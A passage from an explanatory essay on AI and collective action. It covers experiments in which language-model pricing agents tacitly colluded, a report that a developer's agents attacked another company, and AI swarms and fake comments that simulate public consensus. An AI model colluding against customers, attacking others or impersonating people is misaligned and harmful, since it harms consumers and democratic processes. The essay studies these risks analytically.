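These markets were very simple, and real competitors differ in many ways. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a similar experiment with DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents cared about long-term profits, and one impatient agent cared only about immediate profit.

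| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Collusion largely disappeared with five sellers. It also failed when a language model faced simpler pricing software that learns by trial and error, because the simpler software could not interpret the language model's signals. A difference in model size hardly mattered, since the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The result for the impatient seller suggests that disagreement inside companies could protect customers. A manager who needs a good result this year may cut prices even when the owners would do better by keeping them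 high.

Having five sellers does not always keep prices competitive. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five AI-run companies chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and prices averaged 12% to 32% above the competitive level. Most of the increase came from the leading companies producing less, and every company profited from the higher price. The leading companies were like the ground-floor shop that paid into the legal fund whatever the tenants did, except that here the customers bore the cost.

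Keppo and colleagues cite some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues found that pricing software raised profit margins at German petrol stations only where all the local competitors used it. This fits the experiments, in which similar sellers colluded most easily. The experiment with unequal data also supports the reasoning behind the US Department of Justice's case involving RealPage, which makes software for setting rents. The case targeted the sharing of information between competitors, which can help them keep prices high.

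Buyers can collude as well. Fish and colleagues had two AI agents bid against each other for an item that was worth the same to both. When their instructions stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, the agents often bid well below the item's value, at the seller's expense. But there were only two bidders, whereas a city may have 100,000 tenants looking for flats. If one refuses to pay a high rent, another takes the flat, and nobody can punish the one who took it. AI makes tacit collusion easier mainly for small groups, which are usually groups of sellers.

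Personal AI could still help renters find the cheapest home by comparing every rent in a city. Companies would then have a stronger reason to cut rents, because a cut would attract more tenants. But competitors' AI would detect the cut just as quickly, and they could match it before many tenants had moved.

### Who gets to bargain over policy

Companies and officials can also bargain over laws, which bind people who had no part in the deal. Holcombe (2018), in *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government*, argues that legislators, senior officials, well-connected lobbyists and heads of large companies have low transaction costs, so they can easily find each other and make deals. The US Congress, for example, has 535 members, few enough to know one another. Holcombe argues that most citizens face transaction costs too high to take part, so they live with policies that suit the people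 who can.

Holcombe compares this to pollution from a steel mill. The mill and its customers agree on a price that suits them both, while the people who breathe the smoke have no say. Someone shut out of one market deal may take part in the next, but in politics the same people tend to take part for a long time, and Holcombe thinks this is why social scientists can identify them as an elite. He adds that some of the policies they choose are good for most people.

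If high transaction costs keep citizens out of bargaining, cheap AI bargaining might let them in, but it also makes bargaining cheaper for those already taking part, who may benefit first. Suppose a tariff would bring steel producers $1 million and cost consumers $3 million. Organising and lobbying for the tariff would cost the producers $1.2 million, so they don't bother. Organising all the consumers would cost $20 million, far more than the tariff would cost them.

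Now suppose AI cuts both costs by 80%. The producers can organise for $240,000, so they go ahead. The consumers would still need $4 million to prevent a loss of $3 million, so they stay out, and they are worse off than before AI arrived. If AI cuts the original costs by 90% instead, the consumers need only $2 million, and together they could afford to stop the tariff. So a moderate fall in transaction costs can increase the elite's power, and a larger fall can reduce it.

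Holcombe argues that bargaining fails because of transaction costs, but Dixit and Olson's results suggest that free riding can keep a large group out of the bargaining even after those costs have almost disappeared, since each consumer has a reason to let the others pay. Officials also choose whom to deal with. A lobbyist can offer a legislator campaign money or a job for a relative. A million AI representatives can each send a well-argued message, but the legislator has no more time to read than before.

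Companies often want different things from the state, and this gives consumers some protection. For example, car makers buy steel and would lose from a steel tariff, so they may pay to fight it, and consumers would benefit for free. Consumers don't have this protection on issues where the main industries agree.

### When AI developers tried to slow down

Organisations with AI can still struggle to coordinate. In 2026 the leading AI developers found it hard to slow down together, even though some of them said they wanted to. They should be among the best at coordinating, because there are few of them, their leaders can speak to each other directly, and they have the best AI in the world.

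OpenAI and Anthropic each had the authority to slow down without anyone else's consent. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company. But a company that pauses while its competitors carry on may fall behind. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead.

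In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies take in independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei about the pace and promised to take in evaluators too. Other companies were less willing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

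This shows that being few, rich and well informed isn't always enough for organisations to agree. The developers could still agree, as only a few weeks have passed since Amodei's essay. It also doesn't test whether AI representatives would do better, because the companies' leaders made these statements themselves.

The theory of tacit collusion suggests why companies would find it harder to slow AI development together than to keep prices high. A seller can see a competitor's price cut and match it the next day, so the competitor gains little. A developer can't easily tell whether another company has secretly started a large training run, and by the time it finds out, the other company may have a lead that no response can undo. Independent evaluators inside each company could make a secret run easier to detect, but they would help less if a few weeks' head start were enough to win.

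## Individual offers that divide a group

An organisation can also defeat a group by dividing it with separate offers to each member. Accepting is each member's best choice, even though all of them end up worse off when enough accept. Economists worked out how this can happen by studying companies that pay customers not to buy from a rival.

### How $2 can defeat a $300 gain

Three workers are each due a $100 raise. Each can sign away her raise for a payment, and if two sign, the employer can cancel the third worker's raise as well. The employer approaches them one at a time, and each worker knows what the earlier ones decided.

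If the first worker refuses, the employer needs both of the others to sign. Either of them could keep her raise by refusing, so neither will sign for less than $101. The employer will pay the total of $202 because it would save $300. The first worker would then lose her raise and receive nothing, so she is better off signing for $1.

The second worker faces much the same choice. If she refuses, the employer can pay the third worker $101 and save the $200 still at stake. So she also signs for $1, and the employer has cancelled $300 in raises for $2, with nothing going to the third worker.

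In *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) used this kind of reasoning against a Chicago School argument that a monopolist can't profit by paying customers to shun a rival. According to that argument, customers lose more from a monopoly than the monopolist gains, so it can't afford to compensate them. Rasmusen and colleagues replied that it may not have to compensate them all. If a rival needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs, the monopolist can keep it out of the market by signing up enough customers, and those who refused to sign will also have to pay the monopoly price.

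In their example, a seller needs signatures from 90 of its 100 customers. The monopoly costs each customer 14 and earns the seller 10 per customer. Paying 90 customers 14 each would cost 1,260, for a gain of only 1,000. But once the seller has paid 70 of them, it can't recover that 980. It still stands to earn 300 from the other 30, so it would pay 280 for the last 20 signatures. The next ten customers can see that refusing won't stop the seller, so they sign for nothing, and then so do the rest. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so even the first 70 sign for nothing, because the seller can do without any ten customers.

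The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000) added that a seller can succeed even if it approaches all customers at once, by paying some in full and the others nothing. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2015), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, call this a divide-and-conquer strategy. The employer could offer two workers $101 each and the third nothing, for a total of $202. If it had to make all three the same offer, it would need $303 to be sure of winning, which is more than the raises are worth.

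A cheaper common offer could still work if the workers expect each other to sign. Suppose the employer offers all three $50 at once, and a worker thinks each of the others will sign with probability *q*. If she refuses, she keeps her $100 unless both others sign, so refusing is worth 100(1 − *q*²) dollars on average. Signing is better if *q* is above about 71%. If the offer were $1, *q* would have to be above 99%. This is an assurance problem, and it might be enough for all three to meet and promise to refuse.

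### When the strategy fails

The employer's plan works because it needs only two of the three workers to sign. If it needed all three, any one of them could block it, so each would hold out for $101, and the employer would have to spend $303 to save $300. Holding out can ruin a contract for the legal fund, but here it would protect the workers.

The workers are also safe if they can make binding promises to each other. Suppose each agrees to give $100 to charity if she signs the employer's offer. The employer would then have to pay $201 for one signature and $402 for two. A worker who turns down the offer pays nothing, so she has much less reason to stay out of the pledge than out of the legal fund. AI representatives could draw up such a pledge in seconds, but they would have to finish before the employer collected its first signature.

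The employer must also be free to deal with the workers separately. If a union has the sole right to bargain for all three, it can turn down the $2 on their behalf. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) replied to Segal and Whinston in a later paper, also titled *Naked Exclusion*. They agreed that such contracts are normally unprofitable because the signatures cost too much, and that they work only under limited conditions.

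Finally, people have to follow the reasoning and act on it. Boone, Müller and Suetens tested this in *Naked exclusion in the lab* (2011) with 198 students in Copenhagen, in groups of one seller and two buyers. If both buyers refused the seller's payments, each buyer earned 500 points and the seller earned 50. If either accepted, each buyer earned only 165 plus any payment she had accepted, and the seller earned 500 minus what it paid. In theory, a seller that approaches the buyers in turn should always get at least one to accept, and pay at most one point.

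| How the seller made its offers | How often it won | Average paid when it won |
|---|---|---|
| The same offer to both buyers at once | 53% | 286 |
| Separate offers to both at once | 59% | 254 |
| In turn, with the first offer public | 81% | 248 |
| In turn, with the amount of the first offer secret | 74% | 261 |

Approaching the buyers one after the other clearly helped the seller, but it was expensive. Sellers offered first buyers more than 180 points on average, and first buyers almost never accepted less than 35. When the first buyer refused, the seller failed to win over the second about half the time, so refusing helped the buyers far more often than it should have in theory.

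Boone and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people turn down a small share of a sum of money, even though refusing leaves them with nothing. An AI representative designed only to maximize its user's money would accept the $1. Unless such representatives can make binding agreements with each other, workers might do better to answer the employer themselves.

Talking also helps buyers, but less when the seller can offer them different terms. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2007) describes a similar experiment in which buyers could talk beforehand but couldn't make binding promises. When the seller had to offer everyone the same terms, talking made it harder for the seller to win and led it to offer more. The seller won more often when it could make separate offers, even though the buyers could talk.

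### What AI adds

In Boone and colleagues' experiment, sellers had to guess what each buyer would accept. When sellers made offers publicly to one buyer at a time, the buyers approached first accepted 43% of offers between 36 and 135 points but rejected 18% of offers between 236 and 335. If this variation reflects lasting differences between people, a seller who knew what each buyer would accept could have paid less and failed less often.

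A company with detailed records can better guess what each person will accept. Kala (2025) notes that drivers and couriers give platforms data whenever they log in, wait for a job, or accept or reject one, and that platforms can use the data to infer their preferences. If a driver turns down a trip for $12 but accepts similar ones for $15 and $13, the platform can infer that her minimum is probably between $12 and $13.

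AI also makes it easier to approach people separately. A manager can't hold 10,000 private conversations in a day, let alone adjust each offer based on earlier answers, but software could. The workers' AI representatives could compare offers just as quickly, unless the workers had agreed to keep the offers confidential.

Keeping the terms secret can hurt the party that makes the offers. Suppose the employer plans to secretly offer two workers $101 each and the third nothing. It could instead offer the third worker $1. She would accept, assuming that the other two had signed, and the employer could then drop one of the $101 offers and save $100. Because the employer would gain by departing from its plan, the plan can't be an equilibrium.

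Miklós-Thal and Shaffer show that divide-and-conquer fails in this way when offers are secret and simultaneous, under either of economists' usual assumptions about what people believe when they get an unexpected offer. The workers can still lose if each expects the others to sign, and the employer then pays nothing. Their later paper, *Private contracting with externalities* (2017), applies the result to labour relations, among other subjects. Landeo and Spier also found that secret offers weakened the seller.

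But these theoretical results don't cover secret offers made one after another. In Boone and colleagues' experiment, sellers still won 74% of the time when the second buyer knew whether the first had accepted but not for how much. An employer may therefore do best to let workers see that their colleagues have accepted offers, while hiding how much they got.

### The evidence on personal pay and prices

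Ride-hailing apps may already set pay person by person. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) defines such discrimination as giving workers different hourly pay for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas and detailed data on location, behaviour, demand and other factors. The definition also covers how an app hands out jobs. Dubal, a law professor, spent more than eight years among Uber and Lyft drivers who were organising, mostly in the San Francisco area. Drivers found their pay hard to predict, and those most dependent on it often compared the work to gambling.

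Research of this kind can show how drivers experience their pay, but not how the apps calculate it. Dubal suggests that companies may pay each worker the lowest amount their systems predict that worker will accept. Uber has called the idea that it bases prices on profiles of its users "completely unfounded", and Dubal says that outsiders have no way to judge whether Uber's denial is true.

WFDD (2023) reported that two brothers who drive for Uber opened their apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs at slightly different pay. The app might have estimated that one brother would work for less, but it might also have been testing offers at random.

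Drivers' hourly pay can differ even if the app doesn't base it on who they are. Dubal discusses a study of more than a million Uber drivers in which men earned more than women, partly because they had more experience with the app and drove faster. She objects that the company's pay system produces the gap by rewarding experience and speed. The evidence that pay varies for similar work is fairly good, but the evidence that apps estimate the lowest pay each driver will accept is much weaker.

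The evidence on prices is similarly limited. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that companies sell tools that can use data such as a shopper's location and browsing behaviour to set individual prices. Their findings don't show how often two shoppers pay different prices for the same thing.

### Does it make organising harder?

In *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI*, Levine (2026), who works at New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, argues that individual offers divide groups. The paper begins in the spring of 1902, when the price of kosher meat on the Lower East Side jumped from 12 to 18 cents a pound. Two women, Fanny Levy and Sarah Edelson, went door to door to organise a boycott, which grew to about 20,000 people. Within weeks, the price had fallen to 14 cents. If each woman had seen a different price in a delivery app, they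 might not have realised they shared a grievance, and they would not have known which price to put on their leaflets.

A company could also use personal prices to buy off the people most likely to resist. Suppose a butcher has 100 customers, and a boycott works only if 80 of them join. He charges 18 cents a pound, but only 14 cents to the 30 customers he considers most likely to organise. Those 30 then have little reason to boycott, and the other 70 are too few to succeed without them. The butcher gives up four cents a pound on 30 customers instead of on all 100.

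Levine gives a historical example and a thought experiment but no measurements. Dubal says only that unequal pay may undermine organising, because it sets drivers against each other and leaves them wondering what the others have figured out. The drivers she studied were organising anyway. After she posted a draft of her paper online, Uber drivers took up its term and recorded cases of the app offering them different pay for the same ride. People can therefore organise against personalised pay itself, and boycotters can demand one price for everybody instead of a particular price. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by comparing similar groups of workers before and after their pay became personalised.

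### Pooling pay data

Workers who can't see a public rate can try to estimate one by comparing their offers. Suppose five drivers were offered $10, $11, $12, $16 and $21 for the same trip. By comparing, they learn that the average is $14 and that three of them were offered less. This takes little effort if each driver's AI representative reports her offers automatically. The group can also easily prevent free riding by showing the results only to drivers who share their own offers.

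But the list also shows a conflict of interest. If the company paid everyone $14, its costs would stay the same, but the drivers on $16 and $21 would earn less, so they might prefer to keep the current arrangement. Individual offers can divide workers by giving them different interests, as well as by hiding the interests they share.

Dubal reports that workers in the United States and Europe have set up data cooperatives to understand their pay and claim ownership of the data they produce. In the United Kingdom, the App Drivers & Couriers Union used data protection law to claim rights over the data and algorithms that set its members' pay. Dubal doubts that such efforts will achieve much by themselves, because the algorithms keep changing and the companies hold most of the power.

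A union can sometimes force a company to disclose information about its use of AI. According to Fordham Law News, unionised IBM employees in Japan complained in 2020 that the company refused to say how it used AI to help decide on raises. After a labour commission investigated, IBM agreed in a settlement to reveal the 40 categories of data involved. These workers had organised before they got the information, so the case doesn't show that information would help people who aren't organised.

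### What the law can do

In 2025 New York State passed a law requiring sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Sarah Edelson would learn from such a notice that her price was based on her data, but not what Fanny Levy was paying, so the two would still have to compare prices themselves.

When Dubal wrote in 2023, personalised pay was legal in the United States as long as it didn't violate minimum-wage or antidiscrimination laws. California and Washington State had passed laws that specifically allowed it for certain companies. According to Fordham Law News, Zephyr Teachout, another law professor, thought it might count as an unfair trade practice but knew of no case in which anyone had argued this in court.

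Treating drivers as employees would give them a wage floor, overtime pay and the right to form a union, but companies could still personalise pay above the low minimum wage, according to Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*.

Dubal therefore proposes a ban that workers cannot waive. The economics of exclusionary contracts gives a good reason for this condition. If each worker could sign away her protection, and the ban lapsed once enough had, the company could buy the signatures one at a time, as the employer did for $2.

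Equitable Growth asks whether a ban should cover all digital bonuses or allow those that a company offers consistently to every worker. Consistent offers would stop the employer from buying off two of the three workers for $202. But sellers in Boone and colleagues' experiment won 53% of the time even when they had to make both buyers the same offer, and separate offers helped them significantly only when they approached the buyers one after the other. Requiring that everyone get an offer at the same time, and have time to discuss it, could therefore matter as much as requiring equal offers. Boone and colleagues similarly advise antitrust authorities to be alert when a company staggers its exclusive contracts.

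A broad ban would also harm people who gain from individual terms. Suppose a product costs a shop $4, and five customers would pay up to $15 for it while five others would pay up to $7. If the shop must set one price, it earns the most by charging $15, and the second group doesn't buy. If it can offer the second group a personal price of $6, each of them gains $1 and the first group still pays $15. But if competition had kept the price at $7 for everyone, personal pricing could make the first group pay more.

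Workers can also gain from individual terms. Many drivers value choosing their hours, and the study of Uber drivers found that women lost little income by driving at times that fitted around their families. If a hospital pays a nurse extra for a night shift she would otherwise refuse, both gain and her colleagues lose nothing. But the employer that buys two signatures for $1 each takes away a third worker's raise without paying her anything, so a law could restrict such payments and still let the nurse earn her bonus.

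## How monitoring and fake voices hide who else would act

In the last example, a worker signed away her raise for $1 because she could predict what her colleagues would do. Groups can also fail because people who want to act can't tell whether others will. This is the assurance problem in the tenants' rent strike, where each striker stands to gain $200 or lose $500 and so needs more than a 71% chance of success to join. The landlord can stop the strike by making tenants less sure that the others will join, without changing anyone's mind about the rent.

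### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how two groups of very similar people can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she does. Suppose a building has 100 tenants, and those who are ready to strike sign a list in the hallway. One signs immediately, another once she sees one name, another once she sees two, and so on up to a tenant who waits for 99. All 100 end up signing.

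If the tenant who was waiting for one name instead wants to see two, nobody follows the first signer, and the list stops at one name. The two buildings are almost identical, but a visitor who compared the lists would think one was full of angry tenants and the other of contented ones. Granovetter made the same point with a crowd on the edge of a riot.

A landlord can stop more tenants from signing by hiding a single name. If 30 tenants have signed and he covers one signature, a tenant who was waiting for 30 names sees 29 and doesn't sign. The tenants who were waiting for more than 30 names don't sign either.

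Few real groups are so delicately balanced. If two tenants share each threshold from 0 to 49, the list grows faster than the thresholds rise, and the landlord would have to hide more than half of the names to stop its growth. The effect of hiding information therefore depends on how many people are close to joining, which neither the landlord nor the tenants can easily observe.

### Hidden preferences

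People also say things in public that they don't believe, because of social pressure or fear. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. His paper *Now Out of Never* (1991) uses the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many citizens disliked their governments but pretended otherwise, so each underestimated how many others felt the same. Speaking out became safer as more people did it, so a small increase in open opposition could lead many others to stop pretending.

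If 80 tenants want to strike but 70 of them tell everyone they are happy, in case the landlord hears, a tenant who asks around will find only 10 supporters. A survey won't help her much if her neighbours suspect that the landlord can read their answers.

Monitoring makes this worse because participants who are identified can lose more. Suppose the landlord can identify every striker with a camera in the lobby, and will take another $300 from each of them if the strike fails. A striker then loses $800 instead of $500, so she needs at least an 80% chance of success, instead of 71%, for joining to be worthwhile. Her neighbours need the same chance, and because she knows this, she also has to lower her estimate of how many will join.

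### What a tenant can learn from a campaign

Say a tenant starts out thinking that the strike has a 60% chance, which isn't enough for her to join. She then sees a lively online campaign in favour of it. Suppose such a campaign appears 90% of the time when there is enough real support for the strike to succeed, and 20% of the time when there isn't, because a few enthusiasts can sometimes make a lot of noise. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a belief on new evidence, her estimate should rise to

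(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54/0.62 ≈ 87%,

so she joins.

If anyone can use AI to fill a website with invented tenants, a lively campaign is weaker evidence of real support. Suppose such a campaign now appears 80% of the time even when real support is lacking. Her estimate rises only to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.32) ≈ 63%, and she stays at home, even if every message she read came from a real neighbour.

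| How often a campaign appears without enough real support | Her estimate if she sees one | Her estimate if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 16% |
| 54% | 71% | 25% |
| 80% | 63% | 43% |

In this example, the landlord could defeat the strike by creating fake supporters, but only if the tenant knows that fakes are common. If she doesn't, she will still believe that the chance is 87% and join. Since the real chance is 63%, she will lose about $60 on average, and after a failed strike she may not trust the next campaign. The landlord could also invent tenants who oppose the strike, which would discourage anyone who took them for real neighbours.

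### Censoring news of protests

The Chinese government's censors seem to worry more about people acting together than about people complaining. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded posts before the censors could read them, then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. They sorted the posts into 85 topics and found 87 sudden bursts of discussion, each of which they linked to a real event. For each burst, they compared the share of posts that censors deleted with the share deleted on the same topic at other times.

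When the event could bring people together, such as a protest or the arrest of a well-known dissident, the share of deleted posts was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst. It was 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news. Harsh criticism of the state and its leaders did not make a post more likely to be deleted, though the censors did remove pornography and criticism of themselves.

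Some of the deleted posts had nothing to do with opposing the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a false rumour that the iodine in it protects against radiation, and censors deleted many posts about this. The central government supported one environmental activist, but censors deleted posts praising him on a local website, probably because he had a record of organising people.

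This pattern fits Granovetter's model well. Tenants who already know that the rent is too high learn little from another complaint, but news that 30 neighbours are standing in the courtyard may be enough to bring out the next one. King and colleagues cite Kuran for a similar point, that information about a protest encourages people to join even if it doesn't ask them to. But Kuran's theory also implies that censors have a reason to delete criticism, since it shows unhappy citizens that they are not alone, though in 2011 the censors apparently considered criticism less dangerous than news of a protest.

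The study shows what the censors deleted, but not whether the deletions prevented any protests. It also leaves out posts that filters blocked before they appeared and anything people were too afraid to write. Censorship didn't stop people from protesting, since China had 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010, according to an estimate that King and colleagues cite. A 2017 study by Qin, Strömberg and Wu found that the authorities generally don't target local unrest for censorship, and some researchers think that reports of it help the central government monitor local officials.

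In 2011 censors did most of this work by hand. Individual websites employed up to 1,000 of them, and King and colleagues knew of no software nearly as accurate. Language models can now tell a post about a protest in a town from one about the town's fruit harvest, a judgment that used to need a person. So a government could probably censor just as selectively with far fewer staff, and delete more posts before anyone reads them.

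### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether AI surveillance reduces unrest. They combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of facial-recognition AI purchases by local police and security agencies. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area) rose by one standard deviation, these agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

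Comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading, since the places with the most AI may have it because they have more unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside anyone's control. They worked out which local weather conditions make unrest more likely, particularly on days when there is also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether those conditions led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more AI.

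A one-standard-deviation increase in agencies' AI purchases reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half, while cameras without the AI software had no clear effect. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, which suggests that the result isn't just due to some places having more modern or competent governments.

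This is the best evidence here that AI can suppress collective action, but it has limits. Although the weather is effectively random, prefectures choose whether to buy AI, and those that buy a lot may differ in ways the tests missed. In some versions of the analysis, the main estimate is only weakly significant. The estimated reduction is also a quarter of the weather's effect on unrest, which is much less than a quarter of all unrest, and Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They also cite research showing that social media has helped protest movements in many countries, so technology doesn't only favour governments.

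The study can't separate the possible reasons for the effect. Police may use the software to find and arrest organisers, or people may stay at home because they expect the cameras to recognise them. Both would matter most at the start of a protest. The first people to arrive are in a small crowd, where each face is easy to pick out, and everyone with a higher threshold is waiting for them to act first.

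### Fake public comments

Surveillance hides people who would act, and fake voices add people who don't exist or never spoke. The clearest cases come from public consultations, where government agencies invite comments before deciding on a rule. People faked such comments well before generative AI. In 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission was preparing to repeal its net neutrality rules, telecom companies hired firms that flooded it with comments under the names of invented and dead people, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023).

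In a more recent case, the air pollution authority for much of Southern California voted in June 2025 on rules that would have added fees to new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board normally receives only a few comments on an item. This time, more than 20,000 opposing comments arrived through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). The board rejected the rules seven to five.

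The authority's staff contacted a small sample of the people named on the comments. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters, according to a reprint of the report, Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. That is alarming, but five replies are too few to reveal much about the other 20,000. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region, so many of the comments may be real. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick offers AI help with writing individual letters, but software can send a letter in someone else's name whether or not AI wrote it.

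Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if it penalised gas appliances, and the consultant behind the campaign said almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules. According to Canary Media, as of March 2026 the authority's checks had been inconclusive and nobody had opened a formal investigation.

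Similar complaints have come from the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business-backed group used Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI, to send emails about air pollution rules. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) says the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of the emails were sent without the consent of the people named on them. The Sierra Club supports stricter rules, so it is not a neutral source. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), adds that some people named on CiviClick emails in favour of a gas pipeline in North Carolina also knew nothing about them. It remains uncertain whether generative AI wrote the messages in either place.

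A badly designed form can make a movement look bigger than it is, even without AI. Until September 2026, people who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the US government's website for consultations, could enter any number up to 999,999 for how many people it represented, and the website added that number to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one consultation, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

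Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal to change the rules for federal grants, but the real number was about 164,000. Marcum and Haddad don't say that anyone inflated this total on purpose, and a person who uploaded a petition could honestly have entered the number of signatures. But organisers repeated the figure to their supporters. In *What happens now that comments have been submitted* (Koeppel, 2026), the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, told its members that their comments were among nearly 500,000. The members got a false picture of how many others had acted, though nobody was trying to defeat their campaign.

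In theory, numbers like these shouldn't affect federal rules. Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that the substance of the arguments matters more. An agency that follows this principle has no reason to give 20,000 copies of one argument more weight than a single copy. Elected officials may still care about the total, because it suggests how people will vote. A resident who hears that the opposition is overwhelming may also decide not to bother speaking up.

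### AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of fake people who stay active for longer than a comment campaign, which usually ends when the consultation does. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several websites. Older networks of fake accounts could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same time, which a swarm could avoid.

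They warn that a swarm could create a "synthetic consensus" by planting the same opinion in many different communities, so that people think most others hold it. An invented tenant could spend months chatting about broken lifts and football before saying that she would never risk a rent strike. Her neighbours would give her opinion more weight than a stranger's. If 40 tenants in a large online group say the same thing, they will seem to have reached that view independently, although one landlord may control all 40 accounts.

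Schroeder and colleagues note that a swarm could also push people into action. In the hallway where nobody followed the first signer, one invented name would be enough to start the others signing, until all 100 real tenants had joined. An honest organiser might be tempted to invent that name, but if the tenants found out, they would have reason to doubt the next list, including the real names on it.

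The paper presents these harms as possible, depending on how platforms and governments respond. Evidence from before generative AI is fairly reassuring. During a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on people's opinions or on whether they voted. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation relied on human workers, which limited its size and speed, and that it also aimed to spread distrust.

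AI does remove much of the labour, but it doesn't guarantee an audience. People who expect fakes may ignore strangers online. That would protect them from a false consensus, but real organisers would also find it harder to reach anyone who doesn't already know them. Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to retreat into private groups, which can be more trustworthy but show them less of what everyone else thinks. The tenants could meet in the courtyard instead, which wouldn't be possible for a million customers of the same company.

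### Telling real people from fakes

AI can also help to uncover organised campaigns. For *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* (2026), Marcum and Haddad had a language model read about 51,000 published comments on the proposed grant rules and record each one's position. Another step grouped nearly identical letters. About 94% of the comments opposed the proposal, and only about one in eight of those came from a form-letter campaign. The few comments in favour almost all came from organised campaigns. This breakdown is much more useful than the total for judging whether the opposition was real.

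But a form letter isn't necessarily fake, since real people often sign letters that somebody else wrote. The method could also miss fakes that don't look alike. CiviClick advertises custom letters as an alternative to form letters, and if AI writes each letter differently, comparing the wording may no longer reveal a common source.

Platforms can look for accounts that behave in a suspiciously coordinated way, regardless of what they post. Schroeder and colleagues recommend constant monitoring of this kind, along with public audits, but they expect an arms race in which swarms of AI accounts learn to imitate real grassroots movements. For people trying to organise, being mistaken for bots is just as serious a problem. If 60 tenants all start posting about a strike on the same evening, a detector may flag them as bots because they are coordinating. Opponents can also accuse real supporters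 of being fake.

Another approach, proof of personhood, gives people a credential showing that an account belongs to a real person, ideally one who has no other accounts. If every tenant had one, and only accounts with credentials could join the online campaign, the landlord could no longer invent supporters. The chance of seeing a lively campaign without real support might fall from 80% back to 20%, and the tenant who had stayed at home would again give the strike an 87% chance.

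Such credentials wouldn't solve everything. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification, that collecting fingerprints or face scans threatens their privacy, and that criminals can take over verified accounts. A credential also can't prove that its owner means what she says. The landlord could pay ten real tenants to say they oppose the strike. And a shy tenant might let her AI representative write her message, though her support would still be real. Schroeder and colleagues think that using AI openly like this could help people who lack the time or don't speak the language well take part in politics.

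The greatest difficulty is that a system for verifying that people are real can also be used to monitor them. A list of verified tenants who want to strike would reassure the other tenants, but the landlord would like to have it too. Dissidents and whistleblowers often need anonymity to speak safely, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people post anonymously after someone has verified them. With the right cryptography, a tenant could prove she is one of the 100 without revealing which one. Her neighbours would still need to trust whoever issues the credentials, and if that is the landlord's own building app, many will suspect he can look up who signed.

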